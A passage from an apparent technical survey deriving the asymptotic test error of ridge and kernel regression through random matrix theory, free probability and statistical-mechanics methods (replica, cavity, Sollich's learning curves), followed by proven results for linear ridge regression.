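The difficulty is that Q depends on every x_j. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of rank one, separates the two. Let Q_(j) be the resolvent computed without sample j, still with the factor 1/n. Then

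Q x_j = Q_(j) x_j / (1 + x_jᵀQ_(j)x_j/n).

Now x_j and Q_(j) are independent. The quadratic form x_jᵀQ_(j)x_j/n has average Tr(ΣQ_(j))/n over the draw of x_j, and in high dimensions it usually stays close to that average. Leaving out one sample changes the trace term by at most s_1/(nλ), where s_1 is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. All n quadratic forms are therefore close to a single number,

g = Tr(ΣQ)/n.

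This replacement works only if x_j is left out of Σ̂. For n = p, identity covariance and λ = 0.1, g is about 2.70. The quadratic form with the full resolvent, x_jᵀQx_j/n, is g/(1 + g), or about 0.73, because including x_j in Σ̂ shrinks Q in the direction of x_j.

With g in the denominators, the sum becomes

λQ ≈ I − (1/(1 + g))·(1/n)·∑_j Q_(j) x_j x_jᵀ.

Averaging over x_j turns x_jx_jᵀ into Σ, and putting Q back in place of Q_(j) makes little difference. This leaves λQ ≈ I − QΣ/(1 + g), and solving for Q gives

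Q ≈ (Σ/(1 + g) + λI)^(-1) = (1 + g)·(Σ + λ(1 + g)I)^(-1).

Multiplying by λ produces the deterministic equivalent, with

κ = λ(1 + g).

Sampling noise effectively divides the covariance by 1 + g, which is equivalent to multiplying the ridge by 1 + g.

So far g still depends on the random Q. But the equivalent itself gives g ≈ (κ/λ)·(1/n)·∑_i s_i/(s_i + κ), and inserting this into κ = λ + λg yields

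κ = λ + (κ/n)·∑_i s_i/(s_i + κ),

the equation in the first step of the recipe.

The equivalent has a geometric meaning in the ridgeless limit. When p > n and λ goes to zero, λQ becomes the projection onto the directions orthogonal to all the training samples. In the earlier example with 10 large and 1,000 small eigenvalues, the learnabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 are therefore the fractions of each direction's squared length that lie in the span of the 100 samples. Over all 1,010 directions, the learnabilities add up to 100 because the samples span 100 dimensions.

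For identity covariance, the equivalent also yields the Marčenko–Pastur law. It says that λm(−λ) = κ/(1 + κ), and κ has the closed form given in the previous section. Substituting that form and writing z for −λ gives

m(z) = [1 − γ − z − √((z − γ₋)(z − γ₊))]/(2γz).

Between γ₋ and γ₊ the product under the root is negative, so the root is imaginary. Dividing its absolute value by 2πγt gives the Marčenko–Pastur density. For other covariances the density rarely has a closed form, but one can compute it by solving the equation for κ at complex λ.

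For Johnstone's ten eigenvalues and λ = 0.1, the average of 1/(ŝ_i + λ) is 3.31. The deterministic equivalent predicts 2.70, and the shortcut predicts 0.91.

### What the approximation sign means

The equivalent means that, for suitable fixed matrices A, the traces Tr(AλQ) and Tr(Aκ(Σ + κI)^(-1)) are nearly equal. Choosing A = I/p gives the Stieltjes transform, and choosing A = uuᵀ for a unit vector u gives uᵀQu, the resolvent in a single direction. The two sides are not close as matrices. For identity covariance, the right-hand side is a multiple of the identity, while the eigenvalues of λQ are λ/(ŝ_i + λ), which are spread out between 0 and 1.

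A must not depend on the training sample, so the equivalent says nothing directly about products of resolvents. This matters for the bias,

λ²βᵀQΣQβ,

which contains Q twice. Replacing each λQ by its equivalent would give ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i², the numerator of the predicted bias without its denominator. With n = p, identity covariance and λ = 0.01, that comes to about 0.009‖β‖², while the formula gives 0.05‖β‖².

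The reason is easiest to see for identity covariance, where the bias depends on the square of λQ. The equivalent gives the average eigenvalue of λQ correctly, but the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average whenever the eigenvalues are spread out. A second-order equivalent, for two resolvents with Σ between them, has to account for this spread.

### The bias from a derivative in J

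A standard trick produces the second resolvent by differentiation. Add a small multiple of the population covariance to Σ̂ and define

Q_J = (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)^(-1).

The derivative of Q_J with respect to J at J = 0 is −QΣQ. The bias is therefore −λ² times the derivative of βᵀQ_Jβ at J = 0, and βᵀQ_Jβ contains only one resolvent.

Removing samples one at a time works as before. The extra term JΣ simply stays in the matrix, so that

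Q_J ≈ ((J + 1/(1 + g_J))Σ + λI)^(-1), with g_J = Tr(ΣQ_J)/n.

This again has the form λQ_J ≈ κ_J(Σ + κ_J I)^(-1), now with λ/κ_J = J + 1/(1 + g_J). To first order in J, the equation for κ_J is

κ_J·(1 − df1/n + Jκ_J/λ) = λ,

where df1 is evaluated at κ_J. Two derivatives finish the calculation. The derivative of κ·df1 with respect to κ is df2, so differentiating the equation at J = 0 gives

dκ_J/dJ = −(κ²/λ)/(1 − df2/n).

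And the derivative of κ/(s_i + κ) with respect to κ is s_i/(s_i + κ)². Together they turn the bias into

(κ²/(1 − df2/n))·∑_i s_i(u_i·β)²/(s_i + κ)² = ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i²/(1 − df2/n).

The denominator thus arises because κ changes when the matrix is slightly perturbed. Simply multiplying two equivalents leaves out this effect.

Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, avoid the extra parameter. They prove that the Σ between two resolvents can give way to Σ̂ at the cost of a known factor:

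QΣ̂Q ≈ (λ/κ)²·QΣQ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula explains the factor. The left side is the average of Qx_jx_jᵀQ over the samples, and each Qx_j is Q_(j)x_j divided by 1 + g = κ/λ. Since QΣ̂Q is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ, this route obtains the bias from the ordinary equivalent and gives the same formula. Unlike differentiation in J, it also allows the two resolvents to have different penalties. Stark and Dörnemann use this to study estimators that replace the ridge inverse with another continuous function of Σ̂.

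### The variance and the assembled formula

The variance, (σ²/n)·Tr[ΣΣ̂Q²], needs only a derivative in λ. Because Σ̂Q = I − λQ, the product Σ̂Q² equals Q − λQ², which is the derivative of λQ. Hence

variance = (σ²/n)·d/dλ Tr[Σ·λQ] ≈ (σ²/n)·d/dλ (κ·df1) = (σ²/n)·df2·dκ/dλ.

Differentiating κ(1 − df1/n) = λ gives dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − df2/n), so the variance is σ²·df2/(n − df2). Adding the bias, the variance and the noise σ² of the fresh label gives

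test error ≈ [∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²]/(1 − df2/n).

Like the derivation from the conservation law, this calculation differentiates an approximation, without ruling out that the error oscillates rapidly.

Hastie and colleagues close this gap in their proof. For the bias, they bound the higher derivatives in J of both the exact expression and its prediction. These bounds rule out rapid oscillation, so if the two functions are close over a short interval, their slopes are close too. For the variance, both functions are analytic in λ wherever λ has a positive real part. The derivative of an analytic function at a point is bounded by its values on a small circle around that point, so if the two functions are close on the circle, their derivatives are close at the point.

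Their proof also shortens the J step. After a change of variables, Q_J becomes an ordinary resolvent for a different regression problem with covariance eigenvalues s_i/(1 + Js_i/λ). A theorem about single resolvents then applies, without another round of removing samples.

The derivation assumes a positive ridge because g diverges as λ goes to zero when p > n, although λ(1 + g) still converges to a positive κ. To justify the ridgeless formula, Hastie and colleagues compare the ridgeless fit with one that has a very small ridge. If p/n stays away from 1 and the eigenvalues of Σ stay away from 0, the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ also stay away from 0, and a small ridge barely changes the true error or the predicted error.

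### Concentration of quadratic forms

The argument uses two facts about the data. The first is that quadratic forms concentrate, meaning that if a matrix B does not depend on x, then xᵀBx/n is close to Tr(ΣB)/n for nearly every draw of x. Gaussian features with identity covariance have this property. With p = 50, their squared length xᵀx/p has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√p as p grows.

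This does not require the features to be independent of one another. Louart (2021), in *Resolvent Convergence under Heterogeneous Second-Moment Profiles and Quadratic-Form Control*, bounds the error of the equivalent in terms of the fluctuations of quadratic forms, and assumes independence only between samples. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, assume a related concentration condition, which covers features that are smooth functions of a Gaussian vector, provided the functions stretch distances by at most a fixed factor.

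The quadratic forms may fail to concentrate around a single value even when the samples have the correct covariance matrix. Louart simulates samples that point in a uniformly random direction but whose squared length, divided by p, is 1/5 or 9/5 with equal probability. Their covariance is the identity, yet with p = 50 and n = 100 the eigenvalues of Σ̂ do not follow the Marčenko–Pastur law. The quadratic forms cluster around two values, g/5 and 9g/5, so a single g cannot approximate them all.

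Giving each group its own denominator fixes this. The term 1/(1 + g) becomes the average of r/(1 + rg) over the two scales, r = 1/5 and r = 9/5. With p = n/2 and no ridge, the equation for g reduces to 0.36g² = 1, so g = 5/3, compared with 1 under the single-covariance formula. For least squares, g is the variance in units of σ², so uneven sample lengths raise the limiting variance by two thirds even though the covariance is the same.

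### Independence of samples

The other fact is that the samples are independent, so x_j is independent of Q_(j) and each term Q_(j)x_jx_jᵀ has the right average. But the derivation also requires the errors of the n terms to cancel, and the terms are dependent because, for example, Q_(1) and Q_(2) share all but two samples.

Much of the literature used a lemma from a 2011 paper by Rubio and Mestre for this step. In the lemma, each sample has its own matrix, which may depend on all the other samples but not on that one. According to the lemma, if the matrices are bounded in size, the average error of the n quadratic forms goes to zero. Stark and Dörnemann found a counterexample in which each sample is a pair of random signs. The matrix for sample j is 2×2, with zeros on the diagonal and half the product of all the other samples' signs in both other positions. Each quadratic form is then the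 product of every sign in the dataset. This product is the same for all j, so the average is always +1 or −1 and does not approach zero.

Resolvents do not behave like this, because leaving out a second sample changes Q_(j) only slightly. Stark and Dörnemann use this property to prove the averaging step for one and for two resolvents. They stress that their counterexample does not disprove the results of papers that used the lemma. However, the proofs in those papers need an additional argument. One example is a 2021 proof by Patil and colleagues that generalized cross-validation is consistent for ridge regression.

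### What a local law adds

At a fixed positive ridge, the point z = −λ is at least λ away from every eigenvalue of Σ̂, so no eigenvalue of Q exceeds 1/λ. This bound limits the approximation errors, which grow as z approaches the spectrum, where a single eigenvalue can dominate the resolvent.

A local law is a theorem that bounds the error even when z moves towards the spectrum as n grows, including near the edges of the eigenvalue distribution. In the blurred histogram, this means the bins can narrow as the matrix grows, so the law describes small groups of neighbouring eigenvalues, whereas the Marčenko–Pastur law describes only the overall shape of the distribution.

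Some local laws also control the resolvent in each individual direction. The bias requires this because it involves βᵀQ_Jβ, and β is one direction. A bound on Tr(Q)/p is not enough, since an average over p directions can be accurate while a few are far off. For both the bias and the variance, Hastie and colleagues use a directional law that Knowles and Yin proved in 2017. It allows their ridge penalty to shrink nearly as fast as n^(−2/3) as the sample grows.

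A local law requires stronger assumptions on the data, such as finite moments of every order. Stark and Dörnemann show that a result for a single direction does not by itself require a local law. If λ stays fixed, four finite moments are enough for a single direction too, although the error is larger than for an average over all directions.

### A shorter route through free probability

For Gaussian features, Atanasov and colleagues reach the same equivalent with less calculation. They start from the earlier factorisation Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2)WΣ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of standard Gaussian features. Rotating W at random does not change its distribution, so its eigenvectors are unrelated to those of Σ. Large matrices with this property are "free" of each other, and free probability gives rules for the eigenvalues of their sums and products.

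The rule for products uses the S-transform. For a covariance matrix A, let

d = (1/p)·Tr[A(A + λI)^(-1)]

be its degrees of freedom per feature at penalty λ. As the penalty rises, d falls, so each attainable value of d belongs to exactly one penalty, λ_A(d). The S-transform of A, evaluated at −d, is

S_A(−d) = (1 − d)/(d·λ_A(d)).

For the identity matrix, λ_I(d) = (1 − d)/d and the S-transform is 1. In general, S_A(−d) is the ratio of two penalties, λ_I(d)/λ_A(d).

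When two matrices are free of each other, the S-transform of their product is the product of their S-transforms. Hence S_Σ̂(−d) = S_Σ(−d)·S_W(−d), and cancelling the common factor (1 − d)/d leaves

λ_Σ(d) = λ_Σ̂(d)·S_W(−d).

A ridge λ on the sample covariance therefore gives the same degrees of freedom as a ridge κ = λ·S_W(−d) on the population covariance. The ratio κ/λ, which was 1 + g in the first derivation, is the S-transform of the sampling noise.

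Only S_W is missing, and Atanasov and colleagues obtain it without computing a resolvent. Imagine a larger Gaussian dataset with D samples and D features, whose sample covariance has S-transform S_0. Keeping n of the D samples amounts to multiplying by a random projection, rescaled by D/n. The eigenvalues of a projection are all 0 or 1, so its S-transform is easy to compute, and it contributes the factor (1 − d)/(1 − dD/n). Keeping p of the D features then replaces d by dp/D throughout. The result is

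S_W(−d) = S_0(−dp/D)·(1 − dp/D)/(1 − dp/n).

Now let D grow with n and p fixed in proportion to each other. The terms with dp/D vanish, and S_0(0) = 1 because the S-transform at zero is the reciprocal of the average eigenvalue. This leaves

S_W(−d) = 1/(1 − γd).

Since γd = df1/n, the effective ridge is κ = λ/(1 − df1/n), which is the equation for κ again.

To prove the product rule, Atanasov and colleagues expand the resolvent in powers of the noise matrix, average over its random rotation and keep the terms that do not vanish in the limit. The same expansion gives the full matrix equivalent and the match in degrees of freedom. It also shortens the bias calculation. Because Σ̂ + JΣ = Σ^(1/2)(W + JI)Σ^(1/2), adding JΣ only changes the noise from W to W + JI, and κ_J is λ times the S-transform of the new noise.

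According to Yaakoubi and colleagues, random matrix theory and two other techniques for high-dimensional estimation give essentially the same equations for Gaussian data. The techniques differ mainly in which models they can treat rigorously. The free-probability argument relies on the random rotation of W, so it extends to other data only through Gaussian universality. The argument that removes one sample at a time needs only concentration and independence.

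In return, the product rule handles other kinds of noise with little extra work. Suppose the samples are correlated with one another or have unequal scales, described by an n×n matrix C, so that Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2)ZᵀCZΣ^(1/2)/n with Z an n×p matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The effective ridge is then

κ = λ·S_C(−df1/n)/(1 − df1/n).

Louart's samples of two lengths correspond to a diagonal C with half its diagonal entries equal to 1/5 and half equal to 9/5. At p = n/2 and a vanishing ridge, S_C(−1/2) is 5/3, which matches the two-thirds increase found by giving each group of samples its own denominator.

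## Deriving the formula with statistical mechanics

Statistical mechanics predicts the bulk properties of systems with very many interacting parts without tracking each part. A regression with many weights and a random training set is such a system. Physicists began calculating the average error of fits of this kind around 1990, and by 2001 they had essentially the whole formula for the test error. Three of their methods lead to it: the replica method, a differential equation for the effect of adding one training sample, and the cavity method.

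### From the perceptron to kernels

The earliest model was the linear perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose output is a weighted sum of its p inputs. Training it on examples labelled by a "teacher" neuron of the same type amounts to linear regression, here with identity covariance. Krogh and Hertz solved gradient descent for this model in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990). Without noise, generalisation becomes perfect once n reaches p. Training time depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance. The lower end of the Marčenko–Pastur interval reaches zero at n = p, so training time grows like (1 − √(n/p))^(-2) near that point. Label noise adds an error that grows like 1/(√(n/p) − 1) just above n = p, which matches the least-squares limit σ²γ/(1 − γ) there up to a constant factor.

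The same two physicists then added a ridge penalty, which neural-network researchers call weight decay, and explained why it helps in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. A fuller treatment of noise followed in Krogh and Hertz (1992), *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*. *Learning in Large Linear Perceptrons* quotes their result for the error after training. In the notation used here it is

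excess risk = σ²γ·m + λ(σ²γ − λr²)·dm/dλ,

where r² = ‖β‖² and m is the average of Tr(Q)/p, the Stieltjes transform at −λ. The second term vanishes at λ = σ²γ/r², which is also the best ridge.

Results for other covariances came from work on Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel k. If we assume that the target is such a function and that the labels have noise of variance δ, the prediction at a new input x is k_xᵀ(K + δI)^(-1)y. This is kernel ridge regression with nλ = δ, so a learning curve derived for one method also applies to the other.

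Early work took the assumptions to be true, so that v_i² averages s_i and σ² equals nλ. In this matched case, the shortcut of replacing Σ̂ with Σ predicts an excess risk of ∑_i s_iλ/(s_i + λ). Opper and Vivarelli proved that this is a lower bound on the true average. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (2002), derived a more accurate approximation, which amounts to replacing λ with κ:

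excess risk ≈ ∑_i s_iκ/(s_i + κ) = κ·df1.

Adding the noise variance σ² = nλ gives a test error of nκ. So in the matched case, the effective ridge κ is the test error divided by n, just as λ is the noise variance divided by n.

In practice the assumed kernel and noise level are never exactly right. Sollich, in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (2001), let the teacher have its own eigenvalues and its own noise level, and required only that teacher and student share eigenfunctions. Translated into the present notation, the result is

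excess risk ≈ [∑_i (1 − L_i)²·E[v_i²] + σ²·df2/n] / (1 − df2/n).

Adding σ² turns this into the formula for the test error, except that v_i² is averaged over random targets.

Sollich also applied the result to inputs that are lists of d random signs. When d is large, the student learns the target one polynomial degree at a time, and the degrees it has not yet learned act as extra noise. If the student assumes too little noise, the error can peak at each degree, when n is near the number of eigenfunctions of that degree. Simulations with d = 10 showed up to three such peaks, which the theory matched closely. A separate replica calculation indicated that the approximation becomes exact as d grows.

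Nearly two decades later, the link between wide neural networks and kernels revived interest in the problem. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the noise-free formula twice, by Sollich's method and by replicas. They note that their total error agrees with Sollich's when the teacher's noise is zero. They added a breakdown by component and a treatment of fixed targets. The excess risk is quadratic in the target, so it could contain cross terms v_i·v_l, which average out over random targets with independent components but could remain when the target is fixed. Bordelon and colleagues showed that, within Sollich's approximation, these terms vanish for fixed targets too, because the relevant average matrix is diagonal when there are no data and stays diagonal as samples are added. Canatar and colleagues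 then included label noise in the replica calculation and tested the result on image data.

### The replica calculation

The calculation starts by treating the training objective as an energy. For a weight vector w, let

H(w) = ½·∑_j (y_j − x_j·w)² + (nλ/2)·‖w‖².

This is n/2 times the ridge objective, so the ridge estimate β̂ has the lowest energy. At temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution assigns each w the probability density exp(−H(w)/T)/Z, where the partition function Z = ∫exp(−H(w)/T)dw makes the total probability 1. Because H is quadratic, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on β̂, with covariance T(XᵀX + nλI)^(-1). As T goes to zero, the distribution concentrates at β̂.

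We introduce Z because we can compute averages by differentiating its logarithm. If we add a small multiple of some quantity to H and differentiate log Z with respect to the multiplier, we get the average of that quantity, up to a known factor. Canatar and colleagues add terms of this kind to obtain the test error, the training error, the average fitted function and its variance. We still have to average log Z over training sets.

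**Replicas.** The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly, so the method uses the identity

E[log Z] = lim (E[Z^m] − 1)/m as m → 0.

For a positive integer m, Z^m is the partition function of m replicas (copies) of the weight vector, w¹ to w^m, that share the same training set. We calculate E[Z^m] for integer m, then treat m as a real number and let it go to zero.

**Averaging over the data.** On a random sample, replica a makes the error e_a = y − x·w^a. The samples are independent, so the average over the training set is the n-th power of a single average, that of exp(−∑_a e_a²/(2T)). To evaluate it, assume that the errors e_a are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are

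C_ab = σ² + (w^a − β)ᵀΣ(w^b − β).

These covariances are the overlaps. Each one combines the overlap between two replicas, (w^a)ᵀΣw^b, with the overlap of each replica with the target, βᵀΣw^a. The diagonal entry C_aa is the test error of replica a. The Gaussian average equals det(I + C/T)^(-1/2), which gives

E[Z^m] = ∫ exp[−(nλ/(2T))·∑_a ‖w^a‖² − (n/2)·log det(I + C/T)] dw¹…dw^m.

The training samples have disappeared. In exchange, the replicas, which were independent for a given training set, now interact through C.

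**Equivalent replicas and the saddle point.** The next step is to treat the entries of C as variables in their own right, with extra variables that enforce their definition. The integral over the weights is then Gaussian and can be done exactly. The exponent that remains is proportional to n, so for large n a single stationary point, the saddle point, dominates the integral. To find it, assume that all replicas are equivalent: every diagonal entry of C has the same value C_0, and every off-diagonal entry has the same value C. Physicists call this replica symmetry. Writing V = C_0 − C and letting m go to zero, the conditions for a stationary point reduce to

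V = (T + V)·df1/n

C = σ² + ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i² + (df2/n)·C,

with L_i, df1 and df2 evaluated at

κ = λ(1 + V/T).

The effective ridge comes from the determinant. Before averaging, a squared error of one unit per sample lowers the exponent by n/(2T). After averaging, the same error lowers it by only n/(2(T + V)), while the weights still lower it by nλ/(2T) per unit of squared length. Averaging therefore strengthens the ridge penalty relative to the error term by the factor 1 + V/T. Substituting the equation for V into the definition of κ gives κ = λ + (κ/n)·∑_i s_i/(s_i + κ), and solving the equation for C gives the test error formula.

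V is the variance that the Boltzmann distribution adds to a prediction. This distribution is Gaussian with covariance T(XᵀX + nλI)^(-1), so V = T·Tr(ΣQ)/n. V/T is therefore the quantity g from the random matrix derivation, and both methods give κ = λ(1 + g).

As T goes to zero, so does V, and the test error C_0 of each replica becomes C. C is the same at every temperature because the Boltzmann distribution is always centred on β̂. In the earlier identity-covariance example with p/n = 2 and the best ridge, λ = 0.5, V/T is about 2.56 and C equals the test error of 0.89 at every temperature. At T = nλ, the Boltzmann distribution is the Gaussian process posterior, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the target, and V equals κ·df1, the result of Sollich and Halees for the matched case.

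### Which steps lack a proof

The values of a function at the positive integers do not determine its behaviour near zero. For example, adding sin(πm) leaves the values at the integers unchanged but changes the slope at m = 0, which the calculation depends on. The calculation also lets n go to infinity before m goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

For ridge regression, one can avoid both problems. Z is a Gaussian integral for every training set, so

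log Z = −½·log det(XᵀX + nλI) − H(β̂)/T + a constant,

and random matrix theory can average this without replicas. The replica identity is therefore a convenience here, and a separate calculation can check its result.

The Gaussian assumption, which the conservation-law derivation also needs, is the more serious gap. Canatar and colleagues justify it by noting that each e_a is a sum of many uncorrelated terms, but the central limit theorem requires more than that. Their main evidence is again agreement with simulations. A constant eigenfunction also breaks the assumption that the errors have mean zero, so Canatar and colleagues leave it out of the main calculation and add its contribution separately.

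The assumption of equivalent replicas is much safer. It fails in systems such as spin glasses, which have many separate low-energy states. Two replicas may be in the same state or in different ones, so their overlap can take several values and a single number C cannot describe it. Ridge regression with λ > 0 has only one minimum, and its Boltzmann distribution is a single Gaussian around it. On a given training set, all replicas are draws from this Gaussian, and at low temperature they lie close to β̂. Their overlaps therefore agree, and they also agree across training sets if the test error barely varies. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, note that any solution of the optimality conditions of a convex problem is a global optimum, whereas non-convex problems may need a more complicated replica structure. Convexity does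 not justify the Gaussian assumption, however.

### Adding samples continuously

Sollich's method needs no replicas. It follows the error as the training set grows, with the penalty δ = nλ held fixed. Let φ(x) be the vector of eigenfunction values φ_i(x), let S be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and define

A = (S^(-1) + (1/δ)·∑_j φ(x_j)φ(x_j)ᵀ)^(-1).

For a Gaussian process, A is the posterior covariance of the target coefficients, and its trace is the expected excess risk in the matched case. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, one more sample x changes A by

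−AφφᵀA / (δ + φᵀAφ), with φ = φ(x).

The exact average of this ratio is intractable, so Sollich and Halees average the numerator and the denominator separately. Since φφᵀ averages to the identity, the trace of the numerator becomes the average of Tr(A²) and the denominator becomes δ + t, where t is the average of Tr(A). They also treat n as a continuous variable, which turns the change per sample into a derivative.

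The resulting equation for t still contains Tr(A²). To remove it, they add hI to the matrix inside the inverse, where h is an auxiliary number that they set to zero at the end. The derivative of Tr(A) with respect to h is −Tr(A²), so the equation becomes

∂t/∂n = (1/(δ + t))·∂t/∂h.

This partial differential equation has a simple solution. Along certain straight lines in the plane of n and h, t stays constant: whenever n rises by one, h falls by 1/(δ + t). Starting from the point (n, 0) and following its line back to n = 0, we arrive at h = n/(δ + t). At that end there are no data, and t is just ∑_i 1/(1/s_i + h). Therefore

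t = ∑_i 1/(1/s_i + n/(δ + t)).

If we define κ = (δ + t)/n, the right-hand side becomes κ·df1, and the definition of κ becomes κ = λ + κ·df1/n. So n samples have the same effect on t as adding 1/κ to every inverse eigenvalue.

For a mismatched target, the error also involves averages of Tr(AMA) for fixed matrices M. Sollich obtains them by adding a small multiple of M inside the inverse and differentiating, much as the random matrix derivation does with JΣ. The equation for t has t on both sides, so the derivative of t also appears on both sides, and solving for that derivative gives the denominator 1 − df2/n.

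Sollich and Halees computed the leading correction for treating n as continuous and found that it lowers the prediction by about 1% or less. The other approximation, averaging the numerator and denominator separately, is harder to improve on. The next correction requires fourth-order averages of the eigenfunctions, which have no general form, and then an endless series of further averages.

They compared the approximation with simulations of up to 300 samples, using rough and smooth kernels in up to four dimensions. It came closer to the true curves than the bounds known at the time. It was less accurate for Gaussian inputs than for uniform ones. In four dimensions with Gaussian inputs, the true error fell below the approximation at small n, so the approximation is not a lower bound.

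### The cavity method

The cavity method compares a large system with the same system after the addition of one element. Clark and Sompolinsky apply it to kernel ridge regression by writing the fit as two sets of linked errors. Let e_j be the error on training sample j, and let Δ_i be the true coefficient v_i minus the fitted one. Then

e_j = ε_j + ∑_i φ_i(x_j)Δ_i

Δ_i = v_i − (s_i/(nλ))·∑_j φ_i(x_j)e_j.

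The sample errors and the coefficient errors depend only on each other. Clark and Sompolinsky leave out the label noise ε_j, but including it requires no new steps. They treat the values φ_i(x_j) as independent random variables with mean zero and variance one, which need not be Gaussian.

**Adding a sample.** Before the model trains on a new sample, its error η on that sample is an ordinary test error, with mean square E. Once the sample joins the training set, the coefficients adjust to it and reduce the error. If R_i is the change in Δ_i per unit of direct push on Δ_i, the new training error e satisfies

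e = η − (e/(nλ))·∑_i s_iR_i.

Hence e = Rη, where R = 1/(1 + ∑_i s_iR_i/(nλ)).

**Adding a feature.** A new component with eigenvalue s_i and target coefficient v_i disturbs the training errors, which respond by the same factor R. Its own coefficient error becomes

Δ_i = R_i·(v_i − (s_i/(nλ))·ξ), with R_i = 1/(1 + s_iR/λ).

Here ξ is the sum of φ_i(x_j)e_j over the training examples, where e_j is the training error on example j before adding component i. It has mean zero and variance equal to n times the mean squared training error.

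The responses R and R_i depend on each other. Setting R = λ/κ gives R_i = κ/(s_i + κ) = 1 − L_i, and substituting this into the expression for R gives the usual equation for κ. The effective ridge κ therefore tells us how much training on a sample reduces the model's error on it, since training multiplies that error by λ/κ.

It follows that the mean squared training error is (λ/κ)²·E. Squaring and averaging Δ_i then gives

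(1 − L_i)²v_i² + L_i²·E/n.

This is the coefficient error used earlier to explain the denominator, so summing over all components and adding σ² gives the same formula. In the example with λ = 0.5 and κ ≈ 1.78, training on a sample reduces its error to about 28% of what it would otherwise be. Test and training error are averages of squared errors, so a test error of 0.89 corresponds to a training error of about 0.28² × 0.89 ≈ 0.07.

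The derivation from the conservation law only adds features, and the random matrix argument only removes samples. The cavity method uses both operations, so it needs neither the conservation law nor a resolvent, but it assumes that one new feature or sample causes only a small, linear disturbance and that the responses barely fluctuate.

### What the routes add and what they share

The replica method gives the most general description, because log Z describes the whole Boltzmann distribution, including its lowest-energy point. It also applies to problems without a closed-form fit, including many that are not convex. Malzahn and Opper did a related calculation of the partition function for Gaussian processes that allows the expected error to vary across input space. When the error is uniform, they recover the result of Sollich and Halees. Otherwise, the error has the same form but the equation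 for the effective ridge is more complicated. This may explain why the simpler equation did worse with Gaussian inputs, where the error is not uniform.

Sollich's derivation shows how much error each approximation adds, so we know that treating n as continuous adds very little. The cavity method is the shortest of the three, and it relates training and test error sample by sample, whereas the replica calculation gives only their averages.

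The cavity method gives the error in the i-th fitted coefficient as (1 − L_i)²v_i² + L_i²·E/n. Bordelon and colleagues give (1 − L_i)²v_i²/(1 − df2/n) as the error in component i without noise, but this expression is the total error that the target's i-th component causes across all the fitted coefficients. If the target consists of a single component, the expression is zero for all the others, even though the fitted function generally contains some of them because a finite sample cannot separate the components perfectly. Summed over all components, the two expressions give the same total error.

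Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each replaces a fluctuating function of the features with its average. Sollich and Halees constructed a case where this approximation fails. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, and the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for different ones. All N eigenvalues are then 1/N. With no noise and no ridge, the model reproduces the target at every training input and predicts zero elsewhere. If the target is 1 or −1 at every input, the average error is the probability that a test input is not among the n training inputs, which is (1 − 1/N)^n.

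The formula uses only the N equal eigenvalues and predicts a test error of 1 − n/N. For N = 1,000, it predicts 0.5 at n = 500, where the true value is 0.61, and 0 at n = 1,000, where the true value is 0.37. Each eigenfunction is zero at every input but one, so the features are about as far from Gaussian as possible. *Bandwidth Enables Generalization in Quantum Kernel Models* (Canatar, Peters and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple quantum kernel that reduces to this one when each input coordinate is 0 or π.

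## What has been proven for linear ridge regression

The derivations so far drop terms that should be small in large problems. A proof must establish how small these terms are and under what conditions. The theorems below concern linear features x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. Early theorems show that the test error converges to the value given by the formula, often for random targets. Later theorems bound the difference between the two at finite n for a fixed target, and the most general allow infinitely many features.

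### From identity covariance to any covariance

Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, studied Gaussian features with identity covariance, Gaussian noise with σ² = 1, and the best ridge, λ = γ/r². The target can be any fixed vector. Rotating these features does not change their distribution, so all targets of the same length have the same average error. That average is exactly γ times the mean of Tr(Q)/p, and Dicker bounded its distance from γ·m(−λ), where m is the Stieltjes transform of the Marčenko–Pastur law. The bound is of order n^(−1/2) if p/n stays in a range entirely below or entirely above 1, but weakens to order n^(−1/8) if the range includes 1. Dicker also proved that ridge regression with this λ is asymptotically minimax, meaning that in the limit no estimator has a lower worst-case error over all targets of a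 given length.

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) allows any covariance with bounded eigenvalues, as long as the distribution of the eigenvalues converges. The entries of z need not be Gaussian, but they must be independent and identically distributed with a finite twelfth moment. But it assumes a random target, with uncorrelated weights of mean zero and variance r²/p. Random weights simplify the bias, because averaging βᵀMβ over them gives r²·Tr(M)/p for any matrix M. The proof therefore needs only traces, not the resolvent in a single direction. For every fixed λ > 0, the test error converges almost surely to the formula, although the theorem gives no rate. In simulations with 20 training samples, the average error was already close to the limit.

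The best ridge penalty is again λ = σ²γ/r², and the test error there tends to σ²κ/λ for every covariance. Dobriban and Wager deduce a trade-off between predicting labels and estimating weights. When p = n, the product of the test error and the squared estimation error ‖β̂ − β‖² tends to σ²r² for every covariance. In the earlier identity-covariance example with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the test error is 0.640 and the squared estimation error is 0.390, so their product is 0.25. Strongly correlated features make labels easier to predict but individual weights harder to estimate.

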